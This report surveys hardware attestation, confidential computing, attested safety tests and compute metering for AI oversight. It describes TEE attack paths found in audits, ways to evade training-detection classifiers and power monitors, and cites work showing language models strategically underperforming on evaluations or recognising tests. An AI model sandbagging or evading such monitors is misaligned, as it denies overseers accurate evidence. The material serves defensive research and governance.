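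The service also qualifies the earlier claim that TPUs lack confidential computing. In a technical brief, Google describes a hardened TPU platform, available from the sixth generation of the chip, with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". But an inspector of Google would learn little from the attestation, because Google makes the chip, runs the service and checks the attestation itself. Apple's original service has a milder form of this problem, since Apple also makes the chips but lets the user's device check the attestation. WhatsApp's signatures come from AMD, which has no obvious reason to lie for Meta.

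Tinfoil is a smaller company that sells private AI inference. Gloria Z reports that its virtual machine image includes a settings file, and that the kernel's start-up options commit the machine to using that file. The launch measurement covers those options, so a different settings file would produce a different measurement. An outsider with the image and the settings file could work out what the measurement should be. A small program runs before anything else, enforces the settings, collects the GPU's attestation and adds the result to the report the CPU signs.

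An inspector could in principle request an attestation report from any service whose clients check such reports, just as a customer does. She might do better to ask anonymously, because the operator would then find it harder to steer her to a machine kept ready for inspections. Apple and Meta both send requests through an outside relay that hides the user's address, to stop an attacker from steering a chosen person to a compromised machine, and an inspector could connect the same way. No regulator is known to use these services like this, and even a clean report would not reveal a second virtual machine on the same server.

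### The same hash with different behaviour

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit Private Processing before launch. The firm's public report of the results, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues found in 12 weeks, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits later explained the most instructive ones in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

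One problem was that Meta's virtual machine loaded a file of environment variables after the measurement. These are named settings that a program reads when it starts. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD tells the system to load a given piece of code before a program's own. A malicious employee could have used it to load code that copied every message to another server. The attestation would still have passed because the measured files would all have been genuine.

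Another involved the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware it has. The host machine supplies them to the virtual machine, and Meta had not included them in the measurement. An attacker who controlled the host could have used the tables to describe a fake device with the right to read and write any part of memory. The virtual machine would then have granted the device this access, so the attacker would not have needed to break the memory encryption.

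The other two problems were in how the phone checked the report. The phone relied on the security patch level reported by the firmware, which an old, compromised version could falsify. It should have used the patch level in AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key, which the firmware cannot forge. The report also lacked a nonce, so anyone who broke into one machine once could have saved its report and connection keys, then used them to run a fake server anywhere, indefinitely.

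Trail of Bits reports that Meta fixed all four before launch. Of the 28 issues, Meta resolved 16 fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unresolved, with a written justification for each. The phone now gets the patch level from the certificate and supplies a nonce, and a new bootloader checks the ACPI tables.

The environment variables are still outside the measurement. Meta's code now restricts which characters they can contain and rejects dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD. This is a reasonable defence, but two machines with the same hash can still have different settings. An inspector of the translation firm would need to check every setting the code permits, in case one switches off the safety filter or selects another model.

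The auditors see these as implementation mistakes rather than flaws in the idea of a TEE, and they expect other companies to make the same ones. That seems fair, but it is only partly reassuring, because Meta wanted the auditors to find the gaps and gave them what they needed to do so. A firm under inspection might know of a gap and not disclose it, and the reports the inspector receives would still look normal.

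### After the launch

A launch measurement shows which programs are present, but Gloria Z points out that they might not run. The translation firm's image could include the required safety filter, correctly hashed, and a start-up script that never calls it. Tinfoil's first program addresses this by enforcing the settings file before the service starts.

The services also try to limit what an intruder could use to change a running system. Apple allows only code on a signed list that nobody can extend until the server restarts, and it omits the remote login tools that administrators normally use. Meta strips non-essential services from its virtual machines and restarts the machines regularly. Restarting limits how long an intrusion can last, provided the attacker cannot break in again.

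### Hashing a model's weights

Hashing a program is straightforward because it is a file, but a model's weights are numbers arranged in many grids, so a hashing scheme has to specify the arrangement too. Gloria Z warns that a careless scheme could give two very different models the same hash, even if the hash function itself is sound.

For example, suppose a scheme hashes only the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. A program could fill a two-by-two grid with these numbers row by row or column by column:

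| Filled by | First row | Second row | Result for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | (1, 3) |
| Columns | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | (1, 2) |

The hash is the same in both cases, but the results differ, and a real model multiplies its inputs by hundreds of such grids. A developer might choose a scheme like this in good faith, to avoid revealing how its model is laid out. A sounder one includes the layout:

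h = H(name₁ ‖ shape₁ ‖ format₁ ‖ data₁ ‖ name₂ ‖ shape₂ ‖ …)

The measurement must cover each grid's name, shape, number format and data, in a fixed order and with the length of every item stated, so that nobody can move the boundary between items unnoticed. It must also cover the program that reads the grids, since that program determines how they are used.

The timing of the hash also matters. Developers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes less memory and runs faster. If the server hashes the weights before quantizing them, the report doesn't cover the weights the GPU actually uses, and unmeasured quantization settings could alter the model. Hashing after quantization avoids this, but the inspector then needs a separate reference value for every format in which the firm runs the model.

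A good hash still identifies only an exact copy. If the firm trains an approved model for one more step, the hash changes completely, and the inspector cannot tell from it whether the new model is almost identical or far more capable. Hashes therefore work for a rule that permits only tested and listed models, because any unlisted model fails the check, but they don't help with a rule against running anything derived from a banned model.

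### How much can stay secret?

AI companies regard their weights, and often their architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the network's layers), as trade secrets. A verifier may not need to see the weights. Gloria Z compares the weights and the user's input to the numbers in a sum, and suggests that a verifier can check the procedure without knowing the numbers. But she leaves the question open, because a verifier who sees only part of the software may find it too hard to judge whether it works correctly.

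For WhatsApp's service, Meta opens the code to researchers but keeps the model weights secret. It loads the weights in a format that can contain only numbers, so nobody can hide a program in the weight file. A researcher can then confirm from the code that the service does not store messages, whatever the weights are. System prompts are harder to classify as code or data because they are data that also serve as instructions. Changing one could make the same model refuse a request that it accepted the day before.

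Architecture is even harder to keep secret, because the inference program has to specify which operations to perform and in what order, so publishing it reveals much of the design. The firm could move those details into a private settings file, but then the inspector could not read something that affects how the system behaves. How much this matters depends on what she is checking. She needs only the hashes to confirm that the server runs the same model as last month. But if she wants to confirm that every request passes through the safety filter, she has to read the code that connects the filter to the model, though perhaps not the code for the model's layers.

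In commercial practice, companies show the secrets to an auditor they choose. NCC Group (2025) carried out a separate audit of WhatsApp's message summaries, mostly by reading source code, and also reviewed system prompt templates that Meta does not publish. Users who trust NCC Group benefit from the review without seeing the secrets. Two rival states would have to agree on an auditor, and each would have to let that auditor read the code of its leading AI companies.

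## What can attestation say about whether an AI system is safe?

If the firm cooperates, the inspector can establish which program and weights a server loaded, but a regulator usually wants to know how the system will behave.

If the translation firm says its service is safe, it could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How far hardware helps |
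|---|---|---|
| These weights ran | A signed report that ties a hash of the weights to the answers | Works on chips sold today |
| This test of these weights gave this result | One signed report covering the weights, questions, scoring program and score | Prototypes and a pilot, on chips sold today |
| This safeguard checked every request | A measured program that handles each request, and proof that no request went around it | A prototype for single requests; no settled method for "every" |
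| The system behaves safely | A judgement about whether the tests and safeguards suit the way people will use it | Hardware can only support the evidence behind the judgement |

### Running a safety test inside a TEE

Developers often test their own models, and readers have to take the published scores on trust. An outside evaluator can send questions to the developer's servers instead, but the developer then has the questions and may train its next model on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but developers rarely hand over their weights.

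Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed running the test in a TEE that keeps each side's secrets from the other:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image, generates a pair of keys and attests to the public one.
2. The developer uses that key to send in encrypted weights, and the auditor uses it to send in encrypted questions and scoring code.
3. The TEE runs the test in a closed-off compartment and produces a single overall score.
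4. It signs a report containing the score and the hashes of the weights, questions and code, and publishes the report in a transparency log.

Under the full design, a user of the deployed model would receive a signed report with each answer, linking the question and answer to the model's hash and score.

Their prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a rentable TEE without a GPU. They tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects; a summarization test; and ToxicChat, which uses real user messages to test whether a model gives toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same tests on a similar CPU without an enclave and ran the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

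| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this ratio is for the CPU without the enclave. At their prices, the attested test cost about 48 times as much as using a GPU. They expected a TEE with a GPU to reduce this to about five times.

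Afterwards, anyone could check in the log that a model with a given hash got a given score on a test with a given hash. Outsiders could also rebuild the public image and inspect it. They could not read the questions, so they would have to rely on the auditor, and on the regulator who approved the test, for assurance that the test was good.

The compression also causes a problem, because the protocol lets a developer test the compressed model and deploy the full one. The attestation shows that one came from the other, but not that they would get the same score. Schnabl and colleagues treat the compressed model as a valid approximation, but in their own runs its accuracy was 7.5 points lower. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two set-ups.

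### The same idea on GPUs

In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran attested tests of three public models with about 4 to 8 billion weights, using an H100 attached to an Intel confidential virtual machine. The tests covered MMLU and German-to-English translation.

They also dealt with data sets too large for protected memory. These stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could alter them after the TEE has hashed them. The program therefore hashes each record at the moment it reads it. Since programs often read records in random order, the combined hash must not depend on the order:

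H(D) = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h is a function that turns it into a large number, and q is a large prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order. Including the position stops the owner from supplying record 9 when the program requests record 5.

Hashing and attestation added 0.9 to 2.5 per cent to the running time of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, when the questions fitted in protected memory, and 7.7 to 11.2 per cent when they stayed on disk. The translation test took at most 0.5 per cent longer. Hashing a record takes about 2.3 milliseconds whatever the task, which is a larger share of the time for a quick multiple-choice question than for a translation that takes seconds.

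These figures exclude the overhead of confidential mode itself, because the comparison runs also used it. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that the mode reduces throughput by 11.5 to 20.2 per cent when the GPU handles many requests at once. This is more than Chrapek and colleagues measured, but far less than the 48-fold overhead of the enclave without a GPU.

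Each report in this system lists the hashes of an operation's inputs and outputs, so a verifier can link several reports into a chain. The firm could use the chain to show that it adapted a model, compressed it, tested the compressed version and then used that version to answer customers. Testing the version it deploys would avoid the approximation in the earlier protocol.

Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, then tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on an H100 in Google's cloud. They used two sets of secret prompts. The first, from the industry group MLCommons, covered hazards such as weapons and cyberattacks and contained only prompts that no model had ever processed. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, handled these prompts and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied the second set.

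Both sides may also want to hide some of their code. The proposed design lets them do so if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this condition was too much work for the project, so AVERI accepted that part of the code would go uninspected. Google also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators were relying on Google to vouch for a system meant to keep their questions from Google.

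Trask and colleagues report no scores and do not link the tested weights to Google's public service. The pilot is evidence that organizations with competing secrets can agree to such a test, but not that Gemini is safe. The researchers found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than hardware speed did. They name testing models that need many GPUs as the next step.

### A filter on the answers

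Gloria Z suggests building access controls, logging and filters into the attested software. A filter is a program, often a small AI model, that checks requests or answers and blocks any that break a rule. An inspector could then confirm from the code that requests pass through all three, without reading anybody's messages.

Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system of this kind for AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). A public program containing the filter starts in a Nitro Enclave, which measures it. The developer then loads a private agent, which the measurement does not cover, and the public program controls what goes in and out. For each answer, the enclave can sign a report containing the program's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. Jin and colleagues made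 210 attempts to change the filter's code, the report or the answer, and verification caught them all. Answers took about a third longer, and the server cost $0.19 an hour instead of $0.01.

Suppose a developer uses this system to run a financial news bot on the messaging service Telegram. The filter is Llama Guard 3, a public Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. A user asks about a share, receives an answer and requests proof. If the proof is valid, he knows that:

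- an Amazon enclave ran the published program with the published filter settings;
- the program received his question and produced this answer, which nobody has changed since;
- the program applied its filtering procedure before it released the answer.

He does not know:

- which model wrote the answer, because the agent in the experiments called GPT-5.1 over the internet, outside the enclave;
- whether Llama Guard really did the filtering, because the program called it through an outside company as well;
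- what private instructions the agent has, or whether the developer studied the public filter to find wording that gets misleading advice past it;
- whether the filter was right, since on ToxicChat it missed 46 per cent of the unsafe texts, and 41 per cent of those it flagged were safe;
- whether the bot's other answers went through the program at all.

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety. Some of the gaps can be fixed technically. A developer could run the filter model on a GPU in the same protected machine and attest the model's weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues found that attesting the model, the prompts and the answers added 4 to 11 per cent to the running time of 50-prompt conversations. Hashing the weights took nearly all of the added time, and a service could do this once at startup. Jin and colleagues also suggest restricting the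 private agent to written instructions, so that it cannot run commands that bypass the filter.

Proving that the filter checked every request is harder. The users' software could reject any answer without a valid proof, as the phone rejects an unattested server in WhatsApp's service. But the developer could give its own staff, or a favoured customer, a version of the software that accepts answers without one.

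### From the test to the deployed system

Even if the firm's model passes an attested test and the report is genuine, the model may still behave badly in use. The simplest reason is that the test was too small. If a model gives no bad answers to 500 randomly chosen prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would give about 6,000 bad answers daily. This estimate also assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, and attackers will make sure that theirs differ. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, make up 1.78 per cent of the ToxicChat dataset, so a random sample of 500 prompts from it would contain only about nine.

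A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models can strategically underperform on evaluations (cited in Schnabl and colleagues). A TEE does not prevent this, because a model with the same weights and hash can respond differently to prompts that look like a test. Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the questions may still look like a test. An evaluator could instead take prompts from real use and send them through the public service, relying on attestation to confirm that the right model answered. This would remove some of the clues, though perhaps not all.

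The firm may also deploy the model with software that the evaluator did not test. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that an agent's abilities depend on the software around the model as much as on the model. A test in which a model answers single questions is therefore weak evidence about what the same weights can do with web access, memory and permission to run commands. The measurement can cover part of this software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the program that runs it and the system prompt. But nobody can hash in advance the web pages an agent will read or the messages other agents will send it.

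Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also help in testing highly capable models, because an enclave would halt if a model altered its own weights or the limits placed on it. The hardware takes its measurement only at the enclave's launch, so software would have to keep re-measuring the files that hold the weights and limits while the model runs.

### Why the link between test and deployment still matters

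Even without interfering with a test, a developer can cheat by submitting one model and selling another. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that outside testers who probe a service cannot confirm that it is running the expected version of the model. Developers also have reason to be selective. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues' finding that one leading developer tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the best scorer.

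Attestation ties a test score to the hash of one model, and the user's software can reject a model with any other hash. The developer could still test 27 variants and deploy the one with the luckiest score, so the log would also have to record the tests that went badly. Attestation would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version or mixing up two sets of results. Schnabl and colleagues add that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the model driving it had passed its audit.

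Being able to confirm which weights a service uses is a substantial benefit, because benchmark scores, reports from people who tried to break a model and studies of its internal workings all concern particular weights. If nobody can confirm that a service uses those weights, a regulator has little basis for applying the findings to it.

### Why an accurate FLOP count is a weak guide to danger

Compute thresholds avoid the problems of testing, but training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's ability, and counting compute more accurately would not improve the proxy. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to obtain a capable model while staying below a threshold, all of which work even if compute is counted accurately.

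Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on a small set of examples, needs very little computing but can change a model a great deal. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites Qi and colleagues, who compromised a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification is significant. Gomes notes that the most dangerous changes fall far below that threshold.

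Developers can also reuse a larger model, for instance by training a small model to imitate its answers. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability without another expensive training run.

In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, enlarges it and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. They suggest halving the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP for models made this way, which corresponds to a 50 per cent saving. With a 76 per cent saving, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model using 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the lower threshold.

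The remaining loophole is to spend more computing at inference, after training has finished. Pistillo and Villalobos start from a model whose size and training data are in the most efficient balance, and put its inference computing at roughly the square root of its training computing, or slightly less. Common rules of thumb explain why. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, an efficient run uses about 20 tokens for each weight, and producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per weight. For N weights and a training total of C:

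C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

FLOP per token ≈ 2N ≈ 0.18 × √C

For a training run of 10^24 FLOP, this gives about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, close to the 10^11 that Pistillo and Villalobos use. If the developer raises this figure to 10^14, for example by having the model reason at length or attempt a problem many times, the model uses a thousand times as much compute as in Pistillo and Villalobos's baseline, and none of it counts towards the training total. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might require only 10^24 in one that computes heavily at inference, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. The EU threshold, the revoked US reporting order and the UK's voluntary code attach no duties to inference.

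Attested records could narrow the loopholes that involve building on an existing model. If each model's record included the hash of the model it came from, as in Chantasantitam and colleagues' chains, a regulator could add the computing used for the parent to the child's total. The parent would also need a record, and a model downloaded from the internet may not have one. Such records would not address heavy use of computing at inference.

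Ansari, like Erben and colleagues, would still use training-compute thresholds to make a first selection of models. Ansari also cites other work by Pistillo and colleagues, which defends the thresholds provided that regulators also test what models can do and monitor them after release. For a first selection, the FLOP count only has to be accurate enough to pick out the models that need testing.

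## Can a chip measure how much computing it has done, and of what kind?

At present, the developer supplies the FLOP count. With on-chip metering, the chip would instead count its own operations, memory traffic or communication, in a form the operator could not alter without being detected. Today's AI chips have counters, but they lack this protection.

### The counters in today's GPUs

According to a RAND study that Ansari cites, the H100 has performance counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, and NVLink and PCIe traffic, and it also tracks its power use. Programmers use the counters to find out why their software is slow, so Nvidia had little reason to protect them from the machine's owner. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the host machine can reset, forge or suppress such counters, and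 that the H100 has no sealed log for the readings.

So if the translation firm sends the inspector its counter readings, she still has to trust the firm that they are accurate. To avoid this, the chip would have to sign the readings before the firm's software could change them. The H100's attestation report does not solve this problem, because it contains no totals of work done.

The restrictions on tracing and timing that Asad and Grunseid found in confidential mode make metering even harder. An inspector might need only one total per day, which would reveal far less about a customer's data than a detailed trace, so privacy and metering may be compatible. But Nvidia would have to design and protect such a meter.

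### What a FLOP count leaves open

Suppose the firm uses all 10,000 of its GPUs to train one model. Each is rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, and the run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, a fraction called utilisation.

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

An inspector can count GPUs and days but cannot see utilisation. If the firm claims 30 per cent utilisation, the same 29 days come to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. A trustworthy meter would settle the question if everyone agreed on what it should count.

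The first difficulty is that the count depends on number format. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, list the top speeds of Nvidia's older A100 as 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers in its ordinary cores, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. An hour at full speed can therefore add 32 times as much to the count with 8-bit integers as with 32-bit numbers, although each 8-bit operation is much less precise. The revoked US reporting order counted both integer and floating-point operations, whereas the EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so a meter that followed the EU wording literally would ignore training done in integers.

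Sparsity causes a similar problem. Recent Nvidia GPUs can skip half the multiplications in a layer if two of every four weights are zero, and Nvidia's highest advertised speeds include the skipped ones. A meter that counts only the operations performed would give half the advertised figure.

A chip may also do more arithmetic than the training method needs. The usual estimate of 6 FLOP per weight per token includes 2 for running the example through the network and 4 for working out how to adjust the weights. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them, which can add another 2. The meter would then show 10^25 FLOP for a run estimated at 7.5 × 10^24 by the usual method.

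Finally, a threshold applies to a whole model, but a meter counts the work of one chip, so somebody has to combine the counts without including the same work twice. Suppose two GPUs each do one unit of training and merge their results. Each now holds a model that took two units of work, and its record says so. Each then does another unit, which brings its record to three, and they merge again. Adding the records gives six units, but the GPUs have done only four. To avoid this, the records would have to identify which chip did each piece of work.

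A regulator can resolve most of these questions by writing a precise definition. For a first selection of models, an error of a few per cent hardly matters, but a factor of two from the choice of number format does. Even a perfect count would not show what the operations were for, because 10,000 GPUs answering customers' requests for a month at the same utilisation would also reach 10^25 operations.

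### Three designs for a meter

The cheapest design keeps the existing counters and protects them. The RAND study suggests adding logic that sets a maximum value according to a licence. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes the other requirements: a path from the counter to the monitoring software that the owner cannot tamper with, signed readings protected against replay, and attestation of the monitoring software itself. Kimpson and colleagues say such protected paths and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist. Ansari considers this design the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware interfaces expose the counters.

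Another design adds a separate processor to monitor the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting both in a sealed unit called a FlexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several positions for the second processor. Placing it on the AI chip itself would give it the best access to data and make its signals hardest for an attacker to alter, but the chip's manufacturer would have to cooperate. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work on them starts.

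A processor added to existing servers could arrive sooner. It might occupy a spare PCIe slot and read the GPU's memory, but Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks such access, another case of privacy protection hindering metering. Petrie and Aarne prefer to replace or modify the network card so that everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the processor. The inspector would then not have to trust the accelerator's internals. But the processor could not observe individual multiplications, so it would have to infer the amount of computing from the data that passed through. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much routing all this traffic through one processor would slow the system, and that the scheme fails if an attacker defeats that processor.

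In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes dividing the metering among thousands of small security blocks on the AI chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block stops an essential part of the chip until it receives a new signed authorisation. An attacker would have to defeat the blocks one by one, though Ansari points out that the blocks have no single protective boundary around them.

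Petrie puts each block at under 40,000 transistors and says that even 10,000 of them would take up very little of the chip. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so the figures work out as follows:

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10^8

4 × 10^8 ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 0.5 per cent

This supports his claim, although the figure is a share of the transistors, not of the area, and leaves out the wiring between each block and the logic it controls. A more serious limitation for an inspector is that an allowance caps how much a chip can be used but doesn't record whether it was used for training or inference.

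None of the three designs has been built as a secure meter. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites Barnett and colleagues' finding that no working prototypes exist. Ansari would use adapted counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and a separate enclosed processor for agreements between states. This division seems sensible, given how long new hardware would take.

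### Timing a GPU with puzzles

Monfared and colleagues try to do without trustworthy counters. A GPU takes longer to solve a puzzle when it is busy with other work, so the inspector's computer can send it a puzzle, check the answer and time the response. Each puzzle includes a nonce so that the firm cannot prepare the answer in advance. The researchers built four kinds of puzzle.

| Challenge | What the GPU must do | What it occupies | Tested on |
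|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try inputs until one has a hash below a target | General-purpose cores and memory | T4, a small older GPU |
| Delay function | Square a large number repeatedly, each step using the last result | General-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply random matrices until a hash of the result falls below a target | Tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic | H100 |
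| Memory residency | Hash scattered parts of a data set stored on the GPU | GPU memory | H100 |

The time to solve a proof-of-work puzzle depends on luck, so a single solving time is a poor measure of a chip's speed. The times follow an exponential distribution, so the average of n solving times has a relative standard error of 1/√n. Monfared and colleagues recommend at least 20 answers, which gives an error of about 22 per cent. Even with 400 answers the error is 5 per cent, so a 10 per cent slowdown would be only two standard errors. The delay function gives much steadier times because the number of steps is fixed and nobody knows a shortcut without the secret factors of the modulus, the large number used in the calculation.

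The matrix puzzle uses matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. The inspector would need a powerful computer to repeat the multiplication, so she uses a check that takes less computation. To test whether C = A × B, she picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. A wrong answer passes one round with a probability of at most 1/2, and five rounds with a probability of at most 1/32. Computers round fractions slightly differently, so she has to allow small discrepancies.

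For the memory challenge, Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, they requested a hash that could be computed quickly only if the data was still in place. When the data was in the server's ordinary memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A language model with 72 billion weights was too large to fit on the GPU alongside the data, so running it pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay.

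The memory challenge used little extra power and hardly slowed other work in a ten-minute test, whereas the other three raised power use and reduced the output of a language model running at the same time. But the memory challenge leaves the firm only about 20 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, so it would be a poor way to monitor a GPU that needs nearly all its memory for an approved model, though it could help confirm that a GPU is idle or doing a small job.

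Monfared and colleagues consider four assumptions about the operator:

- The operator may have altered both the host machine and the GPU.
- A TEE protects the program that runs the test on the host, but the GPU is untrusted.
- The host and GPU both run in the manufacturer's confidential mode.
- The host is trusted, for example because it is tamper-resistant, but the GPU is not.

Monfared and colleagues concentrate on the first case, the hardest, but do not claim that their tests withstand a determined operator. The clearest gap is that a firm could send the puzzle to a second H100. They propose to recognise the GPU model by small rounding differences in its arithmetic, which would expose outsourcing only to a different type of chip. They consider outsourcing to another H100 acceptable, but it would prevent an inspector from finding out what the first H100 is doing.

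They set no threshold for raising an alarm and report no rates of false or missed alarms, though the timings in their charts separate well. The competing programs in the tests were also language models answering requests, so a slow answer shows that another program is using the GPU but not whether that program is training a model. The method is promising but not yet ready for use in inspections.

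### Telling training from other work

Training and inference load a GPU differently. Training has one extra phase to calculate changes to the model's weights and another to apply them, and GPUs that train together exchange data at every step. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, can look for these patterns in hardware readings. Ansari cites one that used power draw, network traffic, memory traffic and processor use to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The data did not include anyone trying to hide what they were running, and in April 2026 Ansari could find no systematic test against people who were.

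Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. They recorded nine standard readings, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Over five rounds, they devised disguises that beat the classifier and retrained it on them. The disguises included slowing the chip's clock, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing short bursts of training into inference.

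The final classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time across the whole collection. A real evader would try something new, so a fairer test for an inspector's purposes is to leave one family of disguises out of the classifier's examples and then test on that family. Average accuracy was then 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent including disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Detection rates for these insider disguises ranged from 43 to 87 per cent. In one of them, the evader ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was low.

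Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, with at least 99.6 per cent detected. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the regular traffic between GPUs, although their nine readings cover PCIe and not NVLink. The high detection rate is encouraging because large training runs need many GPUs.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when an inspector monitors thousands of GPUs. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the recordings that contained no training. At that rate, if all 10,000 of the firm's GPUs were doing honest inference, about 300 would look like they were training in any half-minute. The inspector could demand stronger evidence before acting, but would then miss more of the actual training. All these results also depend on genuine readings, which require the protected counters that nobody has built.

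### Measuring from outside the chip

An inspector could avoid relying on the firm's counters by attaching her own sensor to the power cable. This off-chip method provides some of the same information as on-chip metering and uses existing equipment. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The most recognisable sign of training was a brief dip in power when the GPU updated the weights.

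They also tested four disguises, each time leaving the one being tested out of the classifier's examples. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, a mixture of inference and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. An extra rule that looks for the dip raised detection of this mixture to at least 98 per cent.

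The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. At 69 per cent, a 29-day run would take about three months, which is a deterrent for a large run. The slowdown is less of a deterrent for fine-tuning, which needs little computing, and LoRA is mainly used for fine-tuning.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe on an H200 but tested only whether the current matched the operator's declared work. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows containing training, disguised or not. In a continuous test it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the GPU ran inference for only about half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest, so the false-alarm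 rate on a busy GPU remains uncertain.

The inspector must make the reference recordings on the firm's own GPU, where the firm could tamper with them. About 28 minutes of recordings set the alarm level. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to them, the detector missed one hidden run completely and raised no alarm on honest work. The detector still caught ordinary training, so testing it with that would not have revealed the fault. The inspector would have to supervise the recordings and test the detector with training that closely resembles permitted work.

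The experiment used one small model on one GPU, and the operator did not adapt the disguises to the detector. A real service runs many models under changing loads, and the inspector would need a recording of each kind of work. An alarm would also mean only that the work was undeclared, because scientific computing set it off as readily as training did.

### How much computing can a power meter rule out?

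Power readings are much weaker evidence of the amount of computing than of its kind. Every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, the location of the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the firm controls. If it runs its declared work unusually efficiently, it can spend the energy it saves on hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues express the energy limit like this:

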